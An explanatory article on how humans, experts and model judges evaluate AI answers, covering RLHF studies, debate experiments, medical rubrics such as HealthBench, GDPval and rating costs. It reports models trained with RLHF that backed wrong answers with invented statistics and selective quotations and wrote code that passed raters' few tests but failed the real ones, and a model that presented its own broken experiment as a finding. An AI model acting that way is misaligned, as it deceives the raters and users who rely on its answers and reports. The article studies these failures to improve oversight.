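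The raters were better qualified than most crowd contractors. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience for the programming task. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice.

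The reading model had two separate rounds of training, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, raters wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

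| Task and reward | Rise in answers approved | Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, raters approved more of the answers, although the models were barely more accurate. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In one reading condition, the raters were less accurate than chance.

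Raters put as much effort into judging the trained models as the untrained ones, but the answers had changed. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes for both versions. Raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one option at the start of an answer and the other at the end, which raters noticed. After training, it argued consistently and backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests raters tried. One of its programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

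### How much depends on the set-up

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, a rater would need about 16 minutes to read one, but had only three. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the raters mainly lacked time, whereas GPQA's non-experts lacked knowledge. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, and raters with half an hour might have caught many of the false arguments. Still, three minutes is realistic for commercial rating work.

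The training has drawn more serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reran part of the reading experiment. They report in the full post on the ICLR blog that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. Under these conditions, the model could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

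Chandna and colleagues then gave both programs the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

A further experiment isolated the effect of the missing text by keeping Llama 3.1 and the step-by-step reasoning but returning to the shortened stories and again hiding the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full text accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must also have depended on the older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning.

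The LessWrong version of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many developers shorten texts in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. The 2024 paper mentioned neither choice.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and they retrained only the reading model that used general preferences. Their criticism is therefore about how the model came to mislead people. The raters did accept more wrong answers, which is good evidence that a model trained to persuade can mislead capable people who are short of time. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Wen and colleagues' own check supports this narrower conclusion. When they rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the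 remaining errors misled raters far less often. Both models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model that can find the right answer depends less on convincing raters of a wrong one.

### One adviser or two

The main reply is that non-experts can judge hard answers if they have help. For example, a second model might list an answer's faults, or two models might debate, arguing for opposite answers while the rater decides which is right. Supporters of debate expect false claims to be harder to defend when an equally able opponent can attack them.

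In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 68 lay people recruited through Prolific. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, including claims about how well homemade masks block aerosols. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides with references. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Participants could question the models, and a session took about 11 minutes.

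Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, average accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

| Rater's first answer | Adviser's side | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

A wrong adviser talked about half of the raters out of a correct answer. Combining the rows, raters finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held for an adviser that was right a share q of the time, raters' accuracy would be

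0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This is below q once q exceeds about 0.70. With an adviser more accurate than that, a rater who accepted every answer would be right more often than these raters were, but would never catch an error.

Most people already had opinions about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead covers ten scientific and technological developments that few lay people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The 507 participants, also from Prolific, each took part in one of five conditions. In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

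Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group had started unusually low, and its accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the debate had only left people unsure enough to guess again. With around 100 people in the group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Another group offers some reassurance because it started near 50% and still improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, after reading a debate, although this gain was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Discussing the debate with other participants did not raise accuracy further.

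Combining several people's answers worked better. Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident raters, and the resulting group verdicts were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after. Individual raters were also right more often when they were confident. Across two groups, 61.3% of all judgments after a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a developer who kept just those would need several times as many raters.

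Even with this help, people did worse than models working alone. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each chose the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. After reading the debate, GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Debate experiments usually have an adviser who is wrong half the time, but a rater at work knows that the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the second situation in *Confirmation Bias*, using two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

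In a preliminary experiment, 192 people from Prolific could question a chatbot freely before answering. They got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% the model scored by itself. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. In an extended 2025 version of the paper, seeing both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Developers most need raters to catch those errors, so the overall average understates the value of showing raters both arguments.

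Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people relying on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy raises accuracy as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it doesn't protect them when the model is wrong about something they have never studied.

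The main experiment gave raters resources that Google's raters had lacked. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 Upwork freelancers in the United Kingdom, who spent several weeks reading GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researching each one online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, meant to help them test whether its argument was sound. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

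## Professional work graded against criteria written by experts

Professionals in the relevant field should catch more errors than Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did, but no developer can afford to have them read every answer. Developers have therefore begun to pay experts to write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, as well as to rate answers. A model judge can then apply each rubric to thousands of answers.

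### The market for expert judgment

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit professionals to write and rate material for AI developers. Expert work can pay several times the $15 an hour that AWU-CWA and TechEquity found for data workers. Elicit offered people with PhDs $55 an hour, and pay on the GPQA project averaged almost $100 an hour.

Developers also choose experts more carefully than they choose crowd workers. For GDPval, its test of professional work, OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write the tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each expert needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Some buyers get tasks from specialist suppliers instead. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a test released in November 2026 whose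 206 tasks came from 14 such firms, in fields including chip design, law and trading.

Companies that supply experts profit when developers believe experts are necessary. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Forum AI, which builds evaluations around panels of professionals, argues that crowds can't judge specialist answers and that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products. Both points are reasonable, but they also encourage demand for Forum AI's evaluations. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the models it tests. *MDIA* (2026) raises this problem about OpenAI's medical benchmarks.

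Older research on expertise gives a less self-interested reason to hire experts, and a reason to have them write rules. According to Goldfarb and colleagues' summary, psychologists found that expert intuition is reliable when a job has patterns to learn and gives regular feedback, as diagnosis often does, but poor at tasks such as long-range political forecasting. Studies going back to 1954 also found that simple mechanical rules often beat clinicians' unstructured judgment. An expert may therefore contribute more by deciding what to check than by giving an overall impression.

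### How HealthBench turns medical knowledge into points

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some conversations came from a model and others from people trying to make chatbots fail. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) lists seven themes, including emergency referrals, and five aspects of quality.

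Each conversation has its own rubric, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria for the questions used in that paper deducted points.

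A model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

score = points from all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Suppose physicians had written a rubric for the simvastatin question that Google's raters might have faced. Answer A was friendly but approved a dangerous dose, while answer B bluntly gave the correct limit. Suppose B also gave the reason for that limit.

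| Invented criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the limit with amiodarone is 20 mg a day | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains that a higher dose raises the risk of muscle damage | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Tells the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before changing the dose | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Is friendly and easy to follow | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Says that 40 mg is safe with amiodarone | −9 | −9 | 0 |

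The positive criteria add up to 25 points. Answer A scores −5/25, or −20%, and B scores 16/25, or 64%. A still gets credit for its tone, but the physicians gave the dose more weight.

The judge doesn't have to know the limit for simvastatin, since the first criterion contains it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. With a generic rubric, the results depended heavily on which of three models did the grading, but the gap between the models narrowed as the criteria became more specific. The dietitian who set a percentage limit on added sugar in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote this kind of criterion.

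Once physicians have written a rubric, people with no medical training can use it. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. They used GPT-4.1 as the grader because their own coders had no clinical expertise and there were 41,180 criteria to check. The Overviews received 38% of the available points overall, with 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Where physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the Overviews included it.

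The completeness score needs careful interpretation because physicians wrote these criteria for a chatbot's reply, whereas an Overview averaged 283 words and was graded against a median of 12 criteria. A longer text has more opportunities to meet the criteria, even if a patient would prefer a shorter one. OpenAI's later version, HealthBench Professional (2026), adjusts its score for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

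HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' questions about topics such as patient care, paperwork and medical research. According to *MDIA*, OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 real conversations with clinicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties. The best score OpenAI published with the benchmark was 59%, which its own product for clinicians achieved.

### Whether the model grades as a physician would

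HealthBench's developers checked their judge against physicians, much as Elicit's staff check theirs. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which takes some explaining. Take the verdict "met". Precision, P, is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician shares, and recall, R, is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

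Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". If a physician marks 80% of criteria "met" and a judge marks all of them "met", the judge agrees with the physician 80% of the time. But its F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 with physicians was 0.707, and physicians' macro-F1 with one another was 0.681. The model was therefore about as good a substitute for a physician as another physician, at least for deciding whether an answer meets a given criterion. The check doesn't test whether the criteria were the right ones. Agreement among the physicians was also modest, given that they only had to compare an answer with a sentence another physician had written.

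Agreement between physicians also varies with which model's answers they are marking. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared groups of 90 and 45 physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no decisions. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in about 5% to 7% of cases for the three models whose answers produced the most agreement, but in 28% to 29% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An average over all the models would hide this difference. Most of the larger group were junior doctors and most of the smaller group were senior, so experience may explain some of the disagreement.

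The grades that models give depend heavily on how people set the task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two generations of one model family graded the seriousness of 171 omissions from clinical notes. Without a rubric, they agreed 66% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18, because chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. A written rubric made both models grade more severely. When a clinician checked 12 findings graded with the rubric, nine grades matched exactly and the other three were one step apart.

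Breaking a broad criterion into yes-or-no items may also help. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a system that does this with one that scored answers against general principles. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for the first system and 0.43 for the second. The developers were testing their own system, and the two methods differed in more than question format, so the splitting may not account for the whole difference.

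### Errors that no criterion covers

Answer B would still have scored 64% if it had also recommended a harmful dose of a painkiller for muscle pain, because none of the five criteria mentions painkillers. To find out how often rubrics miss such errors, Farrow and colleagues took a model's answers to medical questions and had another model insert one error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. They covered 13 kinds of error, from wrong doses to invented studies, and graded both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric.

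Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two reviewers to a pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. Yet the most common result on every benchmark was that both versions got the same score.

The researchers summarised the results with a measure that counts a tie as half a success:

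A = share of pairs in which the original scored higher + ½ × share of ties

If the original wins 30% of pairs, ties 60% and loses 10%, A is 0.60. Random choice would give 0.50. HealthBench's rubrics reached 0.599, while HealthBench Professional's were close to chance. In this experiment, HealthBench Professional averaged about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so it had fewer chances to cover the altered fact.

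Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these errors could change a patient's care. A physician writing criteria can easily predict that a bad answer might send home a patient with chest pain, but nobody can list every wrong number an answer might contain. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded the HealthBench answers, ties were still the most common result, which suggests that the criteria are a bigger problem than the grader.

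The 0.599 figure may not reflect HealthBench's error rate in ordinary use. A model planted the errors, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch. Nobody had verified that the original answers were free of mistakes, either. But the experiment shows that an answer can get a high rubric score and still contain a dangerous sentence.

Farrow and colleagues ran an automated fact check on 380 pairs with tied scores, splitting each answer into claims and searching the web for evidence on each one. The check flagged the planted error in about 78% of cases. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but no clinician reviewed these flags, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Adding a criterion for each kind of error also helped, but the grader then often rejected real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

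These gaps matter more when developers train models on rubric scores, as some now do. Such training rewards a model for adding whatever the criteria ask for, but not for avoiding errors that no criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

### Professionals comparing professionals' work

GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and sales, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on their own work and produced the document, spreadsheet or presentation it called for. A task took an average of seven hours, and other people reviewed each one at least three times.

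OpenAI tested models on 220 of the tasks. Other experts from the same occupation saw the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, and had to give detailed reasons. They had no list of criteria to score against, so they could object to any fault they noticed, including ones nobody had predicted.

Expert grading is expensive. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. At Elicit's rate of $55 an hour, testing one model would cost at least $109,000. Experts who ranked several pieces at once would need less time.

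OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a value of 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie, then calculated

agreement = average of 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Two opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a clear preference scores 0.5. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% among experts and 65.7% between experts and the automated grader. The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Experts scored about 21 points above that baseline and the automated grader about 16.

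The automated grader also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers. OpenAI left out 12 tasks that the grader couldn't mark reliably, some of which required internet access or programming languages other than Python. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

The experts' grading wasn't perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable styles and Grok occasionally named itself. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Experts can see mistakes that a crowd would miss, but a developer can't tell from a single overall preference how much of a win came from accuracy and how much from presentation.

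Those models are more than a year old, so their scores are little guide to current ones. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing occupations from fields picked by their share of the economy. Their rival test leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields where they expect advanced models to matter most. This disagreement over which work to test doesn't affect the case for having professionals judge it.

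### Staff who grade by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they would expect of a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the rubric.

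Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% was still a failure. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone familiar with such experiments could see that the setup was at fault, but a lay rater might have found the result interesting.

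*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on the next round, which tested those two models and four others. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so a leading score there doesn't mean a model can do the staff's work.

Hong and colleagues had already suggested that models can do well on benchmarks and still fall short at real work because benchmarks tend to consist of tasks a program can mark easily, and developers sometimes train models for them. In October, models had done better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment.

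Even so, results on one organisation's tasks may not carry over to another's. With only 11 tasks, as in October, failing one completely would lower a model's score by nine points. Epoch's staff know the standard for this work better than anyone, but they may also have common preferences, such as how a chart should look, that another employer would not share.

How a benchmark combines criteria into a score can matter as much as who does the grading. HealthBench and Epoch AI report the share of points earned. According to *InclusionMed*, PhysicianBench, a test of work with electronic patient records, counts a case as passed only if the model passes every checkpoint. A program verifies some checkpoints, such as whether the record is now correct, and graders use a rubric for others. The 100 cases have 670 checkpoints, or about seven each. If a model passed each checkpoint 90% of the time and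 its failures were independent, it would pass a case with seven checkpoints only 48% of the time. The stricter rule suits work in which one mistake spoils the result.

### When experts differ by more than the effect

Experts' judgments can be too noisy to settle a question. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether a package of written procedures and analysis tools improved AI agents' research plans. The task was to find a set of genes that predicts which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Two experts scored 21 plans from 1 to 7 without knowing which agents had used the package.

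Plans made with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11. This difference of 0.39 was smaller than the average difference of 0.67 between the two experts' scores for the same plan. The intraclass correlation, which measures how far raters' scores reflect real differences between items, was −0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores therefore gave no sign that the experts agreed on which plans were better, partly because the plans were similar in quality and left little for raters to agree about.

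Averaging over many plans shrinks random differences, so a study can still be useful when disagreement is larger than the effect. This study had too few plans. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.90, so the package may have helped a good deal or not at all. The researchers, who work for the company that publishes the package, say the result is only a reason to run a larger study.

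Four reviewers with some biomedical background, but no specialist knowledge of the task, also rated the plans. For Kimi K2.6, they scored plans made with the package 1.68 points higher than plans made without it, while the experts saw no difference. Yao and colleagues suspect that the package made these plans look better organised without fixing the faults that experts cared about. This comparison is based on only three plans.

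Experts can also disagree with their own earlier scores. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists who had scored business proposals based on patents. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact rate is unreliable, but the experts were clearly not applying a fixed rule.

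Letting one trusted expert set the standard gives a team consistent decisions and somebody to ask when a case is unclear. It also avoids the problem with the three psychiatrists, whose average score would have reflected none of their views. But any bias that expert has affects every rating, and there are no colleague's scores to reveal it. Judging by Lin and colleagues' experts, the consistency may not last either. A developer who relies on one expert can reduce both risks by having a second expert rate a sample independently and having the first rate some old answers again.

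### How much of an expert's judgment fits into rules

Forum AI's method is meant to capture the expert's reasoning as well as the verdict. Goldfarb and colleagues showed senior professionals AI-written answers and asked what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. Staff turned recurring patterns into written standards. Two other experts then applied the standards to the same material, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team revised unclear standards before building a model judge to reproduce the final labels.

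In a test on AI answers about the news, one standard sorted each cited source into a category such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial. Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards agreed well on these categories (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83), and the judge's F1 against the final labels was 0.81. On whether an answer was politically neutral, alpha was 0.72 and F1 was 0.86. The experts agreed slightly less on which way a biased answer leaned, with an alpha of 0.65.

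The most striking result comes from a comparison with judges built without expert help. Each judge had to identify bad sources, and the table shows its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with the experts' standards | 0.79 |
| Codex without them | 0.30 |
| Claude Code without them | 0.03 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model can't close this gap by itself, but their test favoured the guided judge. The experts had defined bad sources as those that were commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside their competence. The two unguided judges had only a minimal description of the task, no labelled examples and one chance to revise. They may have failed mainly because nobody had told them the definition. A fairer test would have given them the definition in a paragraph, or 50 labelled sources to learn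 from. On overall sourcing scores for whole answers, the guided judge's correlation with experts was only 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the unguided judges.

Lin and colleagues had less success with experts' own descriptions of their criteria. They adjusted a small language model (8 billion parameters) to imitate each of their nine experts, first using information about the expert's background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to follow. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The experts had described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. A stronger model might also have made better use of the criteria.

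The two studies are compatible if some judgments are easier to put into words than others. The category of a source is close to a fact. Lin and colleagues' model matched experts' exact scores for a proposal's technical soundness 36% of the time, and this could mostly be assessed from the text. It matched their exact scores for innovation only 4% of the time. An expert judging innovation has to compare the proposal with everything else they know about the field.

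Good written guidelines didn't bring older models up to expert level either. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the full instructions that specialists had followed when labelling texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The best average accuracy for a single model without extended reasoning was 69%, and on one legal task none of these models reached 50%. Current models would probably do better, but a developer would still need expert labels to confirm it.

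### What the same accuracy costs

A crowd worker's hour costs much less than an expert's, but the cheaper rating is only a bargain if the crowd's shared error is small. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the quality of an answer on a five-point scale with an expected squared error of 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 points. By the formula for combining ratings, a group with shared error b and individual noise σ needs

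n = σ² / (0.05 − b²)

ratings. Let each rating take ten minutes and let σ be 1 for everyone. At the $15 an hour that AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported, a crowd rating costs $2.50. At Elicit's $55 an hour, an expert rating costs $9.17.

| Raters | Shared error, in points | Ratings needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 20 | $183 |
| Experts | 0.10 | 25 | $229 |
| Crowd | 0 | 20 | $50 |
| Crowd | 0.10 | 25 | $63 |
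| Crowd | 0.20 | 100 | $250 |
| Crowd | 0.22 | 625 | $1,563 |
| Crowd | 0.25 | No number is enough | – |

If the experts have no shared error, the crowd is cheaper as long as its shared error is below about 0.19 points. The experts' pay hardly changes this threshold. At the $100 an hour that GPQA's contributors earned, 20 expert ratings would cost $333, and the threshold would rise only to about 0.21. A developer deciding between the two should therefore first have experts and crowd workers rate the same small sample, to measure the crowd's shared error.

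The crowd's shared error can be much larger than 0.2. The crowd in Freitag and colleagues' study scored the best German machine translation more than a point higher than professionals did, and more ratings from the same kind of crowd would not have closed that gap. The shared error may be close to zero when raters judge something like which of two answers is easier to follow, and hiring experts for that would waste money.

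A rubric can make grading cheaper because the developer pays for the expert's knowledge once. Say an expert spends an hour writing 12 criteria for a question, at a cost of $55, and a model judge checks each criterion for 0.4 cents, the price Gienapp and colleagues paid for a judgment by GPT-4o. Grading an answer then costs about 5 cents. From the seventh answer onwards, the rubric is cheaper overall than paying an expert $9.17 to rate each answer. But a missing criterion is also an error that all the judges share, so running more model judges on the same rubric won't reduce it. Having an expert read 20 of the graded answers for mistakes that the criteria don't cover would cost another $183 at the same rate.
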